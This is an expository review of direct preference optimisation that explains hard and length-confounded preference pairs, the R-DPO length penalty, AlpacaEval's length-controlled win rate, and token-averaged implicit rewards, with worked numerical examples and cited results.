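# Hard and length-confounded preference pairs in direct preference optimisation

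## Preference pairs, the DPO loss, and what makes a pair hard or length-confounded

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. An annotator marks the better answer in each pair, and training raises the probability of that answer relative to the other. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) introduced the method in *Direct Preference Optimization* as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It spread fast. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) found in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* that nine of the top ten models on Hugging Face's public leaderboard used it.

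Two kinds of preference pair cause problems for DPO. In a hard pair, the model has difficulty learning which answer is preferred. In a length-confounded pair, the chosen answer is also the longer one, so the label may reflect length, quality or both. Many published remedies change how much a pair counts in training, so it helps to first understand how DPO itself weights pairs.

### From a label to a loss

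A preference pair consists of a prompt and two answers, one marked chosen and the other rejected. The annotators may be people, as in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and the Reddit TL;DR summaries, or language models, as in UltraFeedback. In UltraFeedback's collection of about 61,000 pairs, the chosen answer is the one the models rated higher. Either way, the label carries little information. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most data sets rely on a single rater or publish only the majority verdict, so a pair that split the raters 51 to 49 looks the same as one on which they all agreed.

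DPO uses the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, to turn labels into a training signal. The model assumes that every answer has a hidden reward r, and that the probability of an annotator preferring answer 1 to answer 2 is σ(r1 − r2), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. A reward difference of 0 gives a probability of 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 3 gives 95%. The probability depends only on the difference, so adding the same amount to both rewards doesn't change it.

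RLHF fits a separate reward model to the labels and then uses reinforcement learning to push the language model towards high reward. A penalty with strength β holds it close to the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from the end of supervised fine-tuning (SFT, training on example answers). Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this constrained problem has an exact solution. The best model multiplies the reference model's probability of each answer by exp(r/β) and then rescales so that the probabilities add up to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

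r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / ref(answer)] + β log Z

where π is the trained model's probability, ref is the reference model's, and Z is the rescaling constant, a sum over every possible answer to the prompt. Computing Z is hopeless in practice. But it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels as soon as one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. The part that survives, β times the log of the probability ratio, is the implicit reward. The chosen answer's implicit reward minus the rejected answer's is the implicit margin:

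u = β log [π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − β log [π(rejected) / ref(rejected)]

The DPO loss for one pair is −log σ(u). Training minimises the average of this loss over the data, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning.

The gradient of this loss shows what a single pair does to the model:

gradient = −β · σ(−u) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

The bracketed term pushes the chosen answer's probability up and the rejected answer's down, and the factor σ(−u) weights the gradient. At the start of training the model equals its reference, so u is 0 and the weight is 0.5 for every pair. Once a pair reaches u = 3 its weight has fallen to 0.047, while a pair at u = −3, which the model orders wrongly by a wide margin, has weight 0.953. DPO therefore gives the most weight to pairs the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found this weighting necessary because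 a version without it could make the model degenerate. The weight never quite reaches zero, whereas a hinge loss falls linearly up to a set margin and has zero gradient beyond it.

This section uses two invented pairs as running examples. In pair A, the chosen answer has 300 tokens (the word fragments in which language models read and write) and the rejected answer has 150. In pair B, the lengths are reversed. If both pairs have u = 0.5 at some point in training, both have a loss of 0.474 and a gradient weight of σ(−0.5) = 0.378, because the formula has no explicit term for length. Length can still affect u indirectly, since the log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, but anyone who wants DPO to treat A and B differently on purpose has to add something to the method.

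### Four measures of a hard pair

Researchers who write about hard pairs do not all mean the same pairs. At least four measures are in use.

The easiest measure of hardness to obtain is the score gap, which is the chosen answer's rating minus the rejected answer's, as given by annotators or a judge model. A pair is hard if the gap is small. *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition because the ratings already come with the data. By their count, the gap is below 1.0 for about half the pairs in UltraFeedback and about half of those in a smaller set of 7,000 pairs from the company Argilla, so hard pairs are common under this definition.

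Computing a pair's validation loss requires training auxiliary models. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split the data in half at random, trained one model with DPO on each half, and computed each model's DPO loss on the half it had not seen. They did this three times and averaged each pair's three held-out losses. They proposed this average as a stand-in for a more direct measure, the "learned step", which is the training step after which a held-out pair's implicit margin stays above 0.4. On 300 UltraFeedback test pairs, with four models and ten runs per model, the rankings by validation loss and by learned step correlated at 0.92 to 0.93.

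A third measure of difficulty is the implicit margin of the model being trained. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) defines pairs with a small margin as hard and justifies this from the gradient: among pairs with a margin of zero or more, those nearest zero produce the largest updates. The restriction to non-negative margins matters because the gradient weight keeps rising below zero, so the largest weights in a real data set belong to pairs that the model orders wrongly, either because they are subtle or because the label is bad. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, describe the margin as "model-perceived difficulty". The margin is closely related to validation loss, which is −log σ(u) with u taken from a model that never trained on the pair. The two can differ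 when a model memorises its training pairs.

The fourth measure depends only on the reference model. Chen and colleagues define c as the log of the ratio ref(rejected)/ref(chosen), which is positive when the reference model gives the rejected answer the higher probability. Rearranging the definition of u shows that the trained model gives the chosen answer at least as much probability as the rejected one exactly when u ≥ βc. With β = 0.1 and c = 20, the pair reaches this threshold at u = 2, where its loss is 0.127 and its gradient weight has dropped from 0.5 to 0.119. The pair's updates therefore weaken well before the model ranks the chosen answer higher.

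Chen and colleagues checked this on three models (GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B), with three seeds each, trained on Anthropic's HH data. In the run they show in detail, with Pythia 2.8B, DPO had corrected fewer than 10% of the initially misranked pairs by the point of lowest validation loss. The test counts rankings in the training data, so it involves no judge, win rate or answer length. The implicit margins on those pairs mostly grew, so DPO had still learned something from them. But a positive margin means only that the model has moved towards the chosen answer since training began, and it may still give the rejected answer the higher probability. Chen and colleagues care more about the probabilities themselves, since the model generates text from them.

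This last measure depends on answer length, because every additional token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one. Suppose the reference model assigns each token in pairs A and B an average log-probability of −1.1. In pair A the chosen answer then has log-probability −330 and the rejected one −165, so c is 165. In pair B, c is −165. By this measure, pair A is nearly impossible to rank correctly and pair B is trivially easy, although they differ only in length. Chen and colleagues are aware of the effect and also report accuracies with the log-probabilities divided by length. On the validation data of AlpacaFarm, a simulation framework for preference training, four well-known preference-trained chat models gave the chosen answer the higher probability in 40 to 42% of pairs, which is worse than chance. After dividing by length the figure was 53 or 54%, so some pairs count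 as hard under this measure only because their chosen answers are longer.

A few further invented numbers for pair A, still with β = 0.1, show how far the measures can diverge.

| Measure | Value for pair A | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Score gap | ratings of 9 and 4, gap 5 | easy |
| Validation loss | held-out margin −0.4, loss 0.913 | hard: an untrained model has 0.693 |
| Implicit margin in training | u = 0.5 | middling: right order, weight still 0.378 |
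| Reference model's ranking | c = 165, so u must reach 16.5 | very hard |

These observations are consistent with each other. A judge rated the chosen answer much better, models that had not seen the pair predicted the opposite, the model in training has learned the order, perhaps by memorising it, and the reference model assigns a low probability to any 300-token answer.

This also happens in real data, but in a milder form. *Less is More* (2025) compared margins from an external reward model with implicit margins on four data sets and found minimal correlation between them. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) reports correlations of 0.29 to 0.35 between UltraFeedback score gaps and the implicit margins of Llama-3.2-3B trained with three DPO variants that add a margin. The agreement is better for averages over large groups. When Pang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B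 on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs sorted by score gap, the loss fell more slowly and the margins stayed smaller in the sets with smaller gaps. Score gaps are therefore more useful for comparing large groups of pairs than for predicting how hard a single pair will be, so a remedy tested on small-gap pairs may not carry over to pairs with a high validation loss.

Whether hardness is a property of the pair or of the model is also unsettled. Gao and colleagues found that models of 2 to 9 billion parameters learned the test pairs in much the same order, and *Less is More* reports high correlations between the implicit margins of different models. However, Zhang and colleagues estimated the effect of individual training pairs on held-out loss and concluded that a pair which benefits one model may harm another. These findings are compatible, since the order of difficulty may be broadly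 similar across models even if some models can benefit from harder pairs than others. Gao and colleagues also report that larger models can handle a larger share of the difficult pairs.

### Hard is not the same as mislabelled

A preference pair can be hard to learn because its label is wrong or because the chosen answer is only marginally better than the rejected one. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) treats these as separate problems, noise and distinguishability. The distinction matters because a wrong label is worth correcting or discarding, while a correctly labelled subtle pair may be especially useful for training a stronger model. For example, Gao and colleagues observe that mathematical questions are often among the pairs with high validation loss.

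Gao and colleagues also tried to test whether label noise explains the damage from hard pairs. Using Mistral-7B-SFT and the Argilla data, they sorted the pairs by validation loss and reversed the labels of the hardest 40%. If most of those labels had been wrong, reversing them should have helped, but it didn't. They conclude that noise is not the main cause. The judge, a reward model called ArmoRM, compared answers to 805 test prompts with those of GPT-4 Turbo. For this test they plot a raw win rate but don't report the number of seeds, the LC win rate or the mean answer length.

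The test only partly supports that conclusion. It is evidence against the idea that most hard pairs have the wrong label, but it has little bearing on whether many have an arbitrary one. If annotators chose at random when they could not tell two responses apart, reversing their choices would produce another set of random labels, and training should go about as badly as before.

A more selective correction also achieved little. On UltraFeedback, Gao and colleagues reversed only the labels that ArmoRM judged to be wrong. Against a GPT-4 Turbo baseline on AlpacaEval 2, the benchmark described below, Mistral-7B's raw win rate rose from 12.5% to 13.1% and its length-controlled win rate from 15.1% to 15.4%. For Llama-3-8B, the raw rate rose from 15.5% to 15.9% and the length-controlled rate from 18.2% to 19.1%. Gao and colleagues list no seeds or answer lengths for this comparison, and differences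 this small could easily be due to chance. They also note that hard pairs did more damage in UltraFeedback, which is known for its labelling errors, than in the cleaner Argilla set. Labelling noise probably accounts for only part of the difficulty.

### Why a label cannot separate length from quality

Pair A is length-confounded and pair B is not. In commonly used data sets, the imbalance between the two types is modest. Park and colleagues report a mean of 79.6 tokens for chosen answers and 75.7 for rejected ones in HH, and 37.9 and 35.2 in TL;DR. The standard deviations are around 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR, so both sets must contain many pairs like B. Models trained on them with DPO nevertheless write answers about twice as long as those in the data.

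Longer answers are often better, so treating length as a bias and removing it fails. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) splits the quality that a judge perceives into "desirability" and "information mass". Desirability covers properties that do not depend on length, such as consistency and lack of toxicity. Information mass is the amount of information in the answer, measured as conditional entropy, and it tends to grow with length. For example, an answer that includes a necessary proof step is longer than one that omits it, and an annotator who prefers the longer answer is not making a mistake.

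The label on pair A does not show whether the annotator chose the long answer for its quality or its length. Suppose the choice follows the Bradley-Terry model, with a reward difference equal to the true quality difference plus a bonus for each extra token. One annotator gives no length bonus and thinks the chosen answer is better by 1.0. Another thinks it is worse by 0.5 but adds 0.01 for each of the 150 extra tokens, which gives −0.5 + 1.5 = 1.0. Both prefer the long answer 73% of the time. More labels from either annotator would make the 73% estimate more precise but would not show which explanation is right. Pair B is more informative, at least if annotators lean towards length, because its short answer was chosen despite a bonus of 1.5 for the long one.

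Pooling many pairs doesn't solve the problem either. If quality really rises with length, the correlation between length and preference reflects both quality and length bias, and separating them requires information beyond the labels. One test is to have a model reword an answer at greater length without adding content and see whether the preference changes. But as *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) notes, rewording may also change the answer's fluency or style, and if naturally long and short answers are compared instead, they may differ in quality to begin with.

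### Judges, AlpacaEval and the length-controlled win rate

Length can also confound evaluation. Researchers usually report a win rate, the share of prompts on which a judge prefers the trained model's answer to a baseline's. Human judges are expensive, so the judge is normally a strong language model, and such judges tend to favour long answers. Park and colleagues cite an earlier finding that, when GPT-4 compared 13-billion-parameter models with OpenAI's Davinci-003, a model's win rate had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in its answers. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) measures length bias as a judge's accuracy on pairs whose better answer is longer, minus its accuracy on pairs whose better answer is shorter. A judge with accuracies of 80% and 60% respectively has a length bias of 20 points. This calculation requires trustworthy labels,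 because any length bias in the labels affects the result.

Most of this literature uses the AlpacaEval benchmark, which has 805 instructions. GPT-4 Turbo supplies the baseline answers and also acts as the judge. For each instruction, it gives a probability that the evaluated model's answer is better, and the raw win rate is the average of these probabilities. The designers randomised the order of the two answers but did not correct for length, since human annotators had also tended to prefer longer answers. This made the win rate easy to exploit. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) compared the baseline model with itself under different prompts and found that it won 22.9% of the time when told to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

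Their remedy is the length-controlled (LC) win rate, an estimate of what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts:

P(model wins) = σ( model term + φ · tanh(length difference / its standard deviation) + instruction term )

The model term measures how good the model is overall compared with the baseline. The instruction term accounts for how hard each instruction is for the baseline, with difficulties estimated jointly from all models on the leaderboard. In the length term, φ measures how strongly the judge's verdicts on this model follow length, and the tanh flattens the effect of very large differences. The LC win rate is the average predicted probability over the instructions with the length term set to zero. For example, if a model has φ = 0.8 and its answers are one standard deviation longer, but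 it equals the baseline in every other respect, its predicted raw win rate is σ(0.8 × 0.76), about 65%, and its LC win rate is 50%.

On the verbosity test, the correction greatly reduces the effect of length on win rate but doesn't eliminate it. The baseline model's range shrinks from 22.9–64.3% to 41.9–51.6%, while an older version of GPT-4 still varies between 21.6% and 33.8% depending on the prompt. The rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, rises from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The bootstrap p-value is 0.07, so the improvement is probably real, but not certain. A Mistral model trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, drops from 34.9% to 30.0%, while Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter, rises from 29.0% to 40.4%. A raw win rate for a DPO variant is therefore hard to interpret without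 the LC win rate and the mean answer length, and a gain of a point or two also needs to be tested over several seeds.

The regression can also be gamed by shortening answers. Dubois and colleagues cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except for those that beat the baseline at similar length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the regression adjusted it to 25.9% because it attributed the losses to shortness. A penalty on large values of φ brought this down to 12.2%, but the penalty should also under-correct models that are always long-winded. If a model's answers are much longer than the baseline's on every instruction, the tanh is always close to 1, so the length term is nearly constant and the regression can hardly separate it from the model term. The penalty then shifts the effect of length towards the model term.

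The regression doesn't correct for the judge's other biases, such as a preference for lists or for its own style of answer, unless somebody adds a term for them. Dubois and colleagues tested the method only on AlpacaEval's fairly simple English instructions and with one judge prompt. The regression also can't separate padding from substance. If a longer answer won because it included a proof step that the shorter one lacked, setting the length term to zero can remove the credit for that step too.

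## A length penalty inside the DPO loss

The most direct way to make DPO treat pairs A and B differently is to include length in its loss. Park and colleagues did this in 2024, in the first study of length exploitation in DPO, where a model writes longer and longer answers without a matching gain in quality. Their method applies a fixed penalty for every token, and later papers call it R-DPO, short for regularised DPO. Nearly all their experiments use Pythia 2.8B, a research model that was small even then, so the derivation remains more useful than the experimental results.

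### From a price per token to a new loss

RLHF maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the trained model's distribution of answers has moved from the reference model's. Park and colleagues subtract a second penalty, α times the number of tokens:

maximise E[r(answer) − α · length(answer)] − β · KL(π, ref)

Here r is still the hidden reward behind the annotators' choices. The problem has the same form as before, so the exact solution behind ordinary DPO still applies, with r − α · length in place of r:

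π(answer) = ref(answer) · exp[(r(answer) − α · length(answer)) / β] / Z

Each token therefore multiplies an answer's probability by exp(−α/β). With α = 0.005 and β = 0.1, this factor is 0.951, and over 150 extra tokens it compounds to about 0.0006. A longer answer needs an extra reward of 0.75 to make up for those 150 tokens.

Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(answer) = β log [π(answer) / ref(answer)] + α · length(answer) + β log Z

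The last step is to put the reward difference into the Bradley-Terry model. Z cancels, as it does in DPO. The loss for one pair is then

−log σ(u + α · (chosen length − rejected length))

The length term has a plus sign, even though the objective subtracts length, because r is the annotators' whole reward, including whatever they like about long answers. The length term accounts for part of the reward difference, and u only has to account for the rest. Suppose many annotators judge pair A and 73% prefer the long answer, which implies a reward difference of 1. Plain DPO fits these labels with u = 1. With α = 0.005, the length term supplies 0.75, so u = 0.25 is enough. With α = 0.02, it supplies 3, so the best fit is u = −2, which moves the model away from the answer most annotators chose. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization*, also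 explain that a longer chosen answer lowers the margin the model has to learn, and a shorter one raises it.

The derivation does not determine α. Of the two annotators from earlier, one prefers A's long answer for its quality and the other because of a bonus of 0.01 per token. Setting α = 0.01 lowers the reward difference from 1.0 to −0.5 in both cases, which matches the second annotator's view of the quality exactly but is badly wrong for the first. R-DPO removes length bias cleanly only if α equals the annotators' own bonus per token. Otherwise it applies a penalty chosen by the experimenter, which lowers the reward for useful detail as much as for padding.

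### The effect on pairs A and B

The gradient weight changes from σ(−u) to σ(−u − α · (chosen length − rejected length)). The length difference is +150 tokens in pair A and −150 in pair B. With u = 0.5 in both, as before, the weights are:

| | Plain DPO | α = 0.005 | α = 0.02 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pair A (chosen answer longer) | 0.378 | 0.223 | 0.029 |
| Pair B (chosen answer shorter) | 0.378 | 0.562 | 0.924 |

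With the smaller penalty, B counts about two and a half times as much as A. With the larger one, it counts more than 30 times as much, and A has almost no influence on training. Park and colleagues describe the new term as a learning rate for each example, which fits these numbers.

Under a heavy penalty, pair A still pushes the model towards the long answer, only more weakly, because most data sets have one label per pair and the loss for a single label always falls as u rises. The pressure towards short answers comes from pairs like B, which keep a large weight for longer. With α = 0.02, B's weight stays above 0.5 until u reaches 3, whereas in plain DPO it drops below 0.5 as soon as u is positive. Without pairs like B, the penalty could do little more than weaken the push towards long answers.

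### How much longer DPO's answers become

Park and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B on Anthropic's HH dialogues and, separately, on the TL;DR summaries, then sampled 256 answers per run to prompts not seen in training. In both data sets the chosen answers are only a few tokens longer than the rejected ones, but the DPO models wrote answers about twice as long as either kind, many of them longer than nearly anything in the data. This happened at all three values of β tried (0.5, 0.1 and 0.05), and the answers were longest when β was small and the model could move furthest from its reference. With the length penalty, mean length stayed much closer to that of the SFT model.

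The size of the effect varies a lot between models. Park and colleagues also trained Microsoft's Phi-2, with 2.7 billion parameters, on UltraFeedback. DPO raised the mean length only from 252 to 276 tokens, and a penalty of α = 0.05 brought it down to 269. On MT-Bench, a set of two-turn questions that a judge model scores from 1 to 10, the penalised model scored 6.50 and plain DPO 6.48, a negligible difference. Lengthening is still a practical problem. *From Production Traffic to Post-Training* (2026) describes a self-hosted model for company use whose answers on Ru-Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, grew from 1,388 to 2,064 tokens in the first DPO runs.

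### Win rates at equal β and at equal length

Park and colleagues measured quality by having GPT-4 compare each sampled answer with the chosen answer in the data set. The results support two quite different claims.

At equal β, the penalty made the answers much shorter, while the win rate rose slightly on HH and fell slightly on TL;DR. Neither change in win rate was statistically significant. With 256 judgements and a win rate near 50%, a 90% confidence interval extends about 5 points in each direction, so the experiment could easily have missed a real gain or loss of several points. The result is still encouraging because GPT-4 tends to favour long answers, so much shorter answers that win about as often are probably better in other respects.

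The larger figures come from comparing runs with similar answer lengths. Penalised models with a small β wrote answers about as long as those of plain DPO with β = 0.5, and their win rates were significantly higher, by close to 20 points on HH and close to 15 on TL;DR. But plain DPO with β = 0.5 writes short answers only because the high β hardly lets the model change. At the same length, the penalised models had moved significantly further from the reference model. The results therefore show that a length penalty is a better way to keep answers short than a large β, but not that R-DPO beats a well-tuned DPO model by 15 to 20 points.

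Park and colleagues give these win rates and mean lengths only as plots, and they report no LC win rate. They also don't say how many seeds they used, so the confidence intervals probably don't reflect variation between training runs. The paper names the judge as GPT-4-0613 in one place and gpt-4-1106-preview in another. It also attributes part of the equal-length result to runs with β = 0.01, which isn't in its list of tested values and is probably a misprint for 0.1.

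One of the sample HH prompts asks whether anyone can drive a rental truck. The SFT model answered "No." Plain DPO produced a long paragraph that suggests buying a driver's manual on Amazon and ends with a remark about plastic packaging. R-DPO answered in two sentences. GPT-4 preferred this answer to the one in the data set, even though it includes a requirement of two and a half years' driving experience that looks made up. Park and colleagues selected their examples because R-DPO won and the others lost, so they show the method at its best.

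### Different penalties in different experiments

The strength of the penalty changes from one experiment to the next, by a factor of 20 on HH and 25 on TL;DR.

| Experiment | α on HH | α on TL;DR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Distribution of answer lengths | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Win rate against length | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.2 and 0.5 |
| Progress over two epochs | 0.1 | not run |
| Implicit reward against length | 0.005 and 0.01 | 0.02 and 0.05 |

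Part of this is reasonable, because TL;DR summaries are short and the penalty per token has to be higher to have the same effect. One standard deviation of length difference is about 74 tokens in HH and 14 in TL;DR. This shifts the term inside σ by 0.74 on HH with α = 0.01 and by 0.70 on TL;DR with α = 0.05, so these two settings are well matched.

At the largest values of α, however, 0.1 on HH and 0.5 on TL;DR, the same difference in length shifts the term by about 7. At the start of training, a pair then has weight 0.001 if its chosen answer is longer by that amount, and 0.999 if it is shorter by that amount. The model therefore learns almost entirely from pairs in which annotators chose the shorter answer. Deleting the length-confounded pairs might work about as well, but Park and colleagues didn't include that baseline.

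Later users of R-DPO chose smaller penalties for longer chat answers. *Weights-Rotated Preference Optimization for Large Language Models* (2025) tuned R-DPO as a baseline on validation data and selected α = 0.003 with β = 0.1. For pair A, this shifts the term by 0.45 and gives a weight of 0.279. A value of α is therefore hard to interpret without β and the typical answer length.

### Early convergence

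Rafailov and colleagues noticed in their original DPO experiments that the win rate on HH peaks within a few hundred training steps. Park and colleagues suspected that length was the cause. They trained two models on HH for two epochs with β = 0.1, one with plain DPO and one with α = 0.1, and tested them at intervals. Within the first tenth of an epoch, the plain DPO model was writing answers almost twice as long as the SFT model's. Its win rate peaked then, while its answer length and KL divergence continued to rise. The penalised model hardly lengthened its answers at first and improved steadily. After two epochs, it had a higher win rate than the plain DPO model, with almost half the answer length and less than 40% of the KL divergence.

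They interpret this as plain DPO quickly learning to write longer answers, which the judge favours, and then failing to learn subtler features of good answers. The curves fit this account, but they come from one pair of runs with the strongest penalty used on HH. Taken literally, α = 0.1 with β = 0.1 means that each extra token should cut an answer's probability by 63%. The model's answers stayed near the SFT length, so either the published α is wrong or training stopped far from the derived optimum.

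A follow-up by an overlapping group had less favourable results. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia 2.8B on TL;DR with and without the length penalty and had GPT-4 compare the models' summaries with those in the data set. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell, both with and without the penalty. The penalty improved length-corrected win rates, but it didn't prevent the decline and may have made it worse. Length exploitation is therefore at most one reason why DPO models deteriorate with further training.

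### Why the answers outgrow the data

A length gap of three or four tokens in the data does little to explain why a model would double the length of its answers. Park and colleagues looked for the cause in the implicit reward. For models trained with β = 0.1, they plotted implicit reward against length, both for the answers in the preference data and for answers the model itself had written. On the preference data, implicit reward had little or no relation to length, except under a strong penalty, where the relation was negative, as the derivation predicts. On the models' own answers, length accounted for 30 to 46% of the variance in implicit reward, including for penalised models.

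They conclude that DPO suffers from the same weakness as classical RLHF, where a reward model gives unreliable scores to answers unlike those it was trained on. DPO's loss constrains the implicit reward only through differences within training pairs. The model has to extrapolate to every other answer, and it does so along a simple feature like length. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues give a minimal example of how loose the constraint is. Suppose a prompt has three possible answers, and the data contain one vote for the first over the second and one for the reverse. Splitting the probability equally between these two minimises the DPO loss, but so does giving all of it to the third answer, which nobody has rated.

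The same study repeated the length regression with Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. Length explained more of the implicit reward in the smallest model than in the two larger ones, and at every size it explained more when the model had stayed close to its reference model. The study proposes that a model with little capacity, or little freedom to move away from its reference, relies on the simplest features available. If so, the figure of 30 to 46% for a 2.8-billion-parameter model may overstate the problem in much larger ones.

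Some of the correlation would appear even without a length bias. The implicit reward is a sum over tokens, and the terms are positive on average for text the trained model wrote, because a model usually gives its own choices more probability than another model does. If each token adds 0.005, a 100-token answer gets 0.5 and a 200-token answer gets 1.0. For answers from the data set, the terms can have either sign, so length need not matter. This is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect should weaken when the model stays close to the reference, and the follow-up found the opposite. A cleaner test would apply the implicit reward to unusually long answers written by a third model.

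Other explanations start from the training data or the loss itself. Yamamoto and Kawahara (*Style-Debiased DPO*, 2026) cite a recent result that, from the first gradient step, preference training picks up any feature whose average differs between chosen and rejected answers. At that step every pair has weight 0.5, so even a small average gap in length gives the updates a consistent direction. This would help explain why the lengthening starts so early, and it is compatible with faulty extrapolation later. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) instead argues that DPO's optimisation is itself sensitive to length.

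On the extrapolation account, R-DPO's penalty probably offsets the pull towards length without removing it. The penalty is based on the lengths of the training answers, but the exploitation happens on answers the model generates later, where the correlation with length survives. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a general gap between the answers on which developers measure a bias and the answers the optimised model produces.

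### Tests on larger models

Park and colleagues acknowledge that they studied only the DPO objective, mostly on two fairly small public data sets, and that they don't know how the effect changes with model size or data quality. They also note that the method needs an explicit formula for the fault it penalises. Length can be measured by counting tokens, but nobody has a comparable formula for flattery.

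Two later comparisons used models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and reported LC win rates. Liu, Zhou and colleagues started from the chat model OpenChat-3.5 and ran three rounds of DPO. In the second and third rounds, the model wrote pairs of answers, a reward model labelled them, and the loss included a penalty of α = 0.02. In *Token-weighted Direct Preference Optimization with Attention*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested R-DPO as a baseline on two versions of Llama-3-8B. For the SFT version, they used UltraFeedback's answers from various models. For the Instruct version, they used the model's own answers, ranked by a reward model. GPT-4 was the judge in the first study and GPT-4o-mini in the second. All win rates below are from AlpacaEval, against GPT-4 Turbo.

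| Starting model | Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Mean length |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenChat-3.5, 7B | three rounds of DPO | 45.5% | 57.6% | about 5,600 |
| OpenChat-3.5, 7B | the same with penalty | 50.5% | 50.3% | 2,045 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | DPO | 22.9% | 17.7% | 921 |
| Llama-3-8B, SFT | R-DPO | 20.9% | 15.6% | 731 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | DPO | 49.0% | 44.7% | 533 |
| Llama-3-8B, Instruct | R-DPO | 52.1% | 47.0% | 524 |

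The lengths are comparable only within each study. Those for OpenChat use AlpacaEval's own length measure, by which GPT-4 Turbo's answers average 2,049. Those for Llama are token counts on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of 500 difficult user requests.

The penalty is most clearly useful in the OpenChat experiment. Without it, each round of training builds on the longer answers from the previous round, until the answers are nearly three times as long as GPT-4 Turbo's and full of repetition. The penalty would look harmful if judged by raw win rate alone. Even here the evidence is mixed. On Arena-Hard, the penalised model won 20.7% of comparisons, which is more than the 18.1% without the penalty but less than the 22.1% after a single round of plain DPO. Liu, Zhou and colleagues don't report seeds.

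The Llama-3 results are the opposite of what one would expect if R-DPO worked by correcting length-confounded data. A correction should help most with the UltraFeedback pairs, where chosen answers average 269 tokens and rejected ones 235. But R-DPO did worse than DPO there on both AlpacaEval measures, and its win rate on Arena-Hard was 28.7% against DPO's 38.5%. In the pairs for the Instruct model, chosen answers are slightly shorter on average, 357 tokens against 366, and R-DPO did slightly better than DPO. The main comparison gives one figure per method, so differences of two or three points may be noise, but the drop of about ten points on Arena-Hard is less likely to be. In that run, the penalty shortened the answers by about a fifth and seems to have lowered their quality.

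## Removing the effect of token counts from the implicit reward

R-DPO keeps DPO's implicit reward unchanged and adds a separate term for length. Four other methods, all from 2024, change how the reward combines its per-token terms. They do this because DPO sums those terms, so a long answer can have a higher reward than a short one even if none of its tokens is better.

### Why the sum depends on length

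The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so the implicit reward is a sum as well:

implicit reward = β · Σ log [π(token) / ref(token)]

Suppose the trained model gives every token in both answers of pair A about 5% more probability than the reference model does, a log-ratio of 0.05 per token. With β = 0.1, the chosen answer's 300 tokens contribute 1.5 and the rejected answer's 150 tokens contribute 0.75, so u = 0.75. This difference comes only from length, yet DPO's formula gives the chosen answer a 68% chance of being the better one. In pair B the same log-ratios give u = −0.75 and a chance of 32%. Averaging the log-ratios over tokens instead gives every answer 0.05, so the difference is zero in both pairs.

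Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, attribute much of DPO's verbosity to this sum. They argue that DPO overestimates the margin of pairs like A, which then contribute more to the updates, and underestimates the margin of pairs like B, which then contribute less. They are right about the margins when the log-ratios are positive, but their conclusions about the updates don't follow, because DPO's gradient weight falls as u rises. Pair A gets a weight of 0.321 and pair B gets 0.679. In its effect on the weights, the sum acts like an R-DPO penalty with α = 0.005, which also adds 0.75 to A's margin. Log-ratios of −0.05 would reverse the effect.

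The sum can still encourage long answers in another way. A model can lower its loss on pair A by slightly raising the probability of every token that is typical of the data, without learning what makes the chosen answer better. The same change raises the loss on pair B, and with equal numbers of A and B the two effects cancel. But if 60% of pairs are like A and 40% are like B, the uniform log-ratio with the lowest loss is 0.027 per token, which makes the reward for a 300-token answer 0.41 higher than for a 150-token one. The reward therefore depends on length even if the labels are unbiased, but it consistently favours long answers only if the data are also imbalanced, which can happen without biased annotators.

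Lu and colleagues tested the effect by taking two subsets of 27,000 pairs each from UltraFeedback, one with only longer chosen answers and the other with only shorter ones. They trained Tulu-2-13B-SFT, an open 13-billion-parameter model, on each subset and on the full data, and averaged its accuracy over five benchmarks. The untrained model scored 49.7. DPO reached 51.0 with the longer chosen answers and 52.0 with the full data, but fell to 40.6 with the shorter ones, where its score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, dropped from 37.2 to 6.0. SamPO, the method that Lu and colleagues propose, scored 50.8 with the longer chosen answers, 52.8 with the full data, and 49.7 with the shorter ones, the same as the untrained model.

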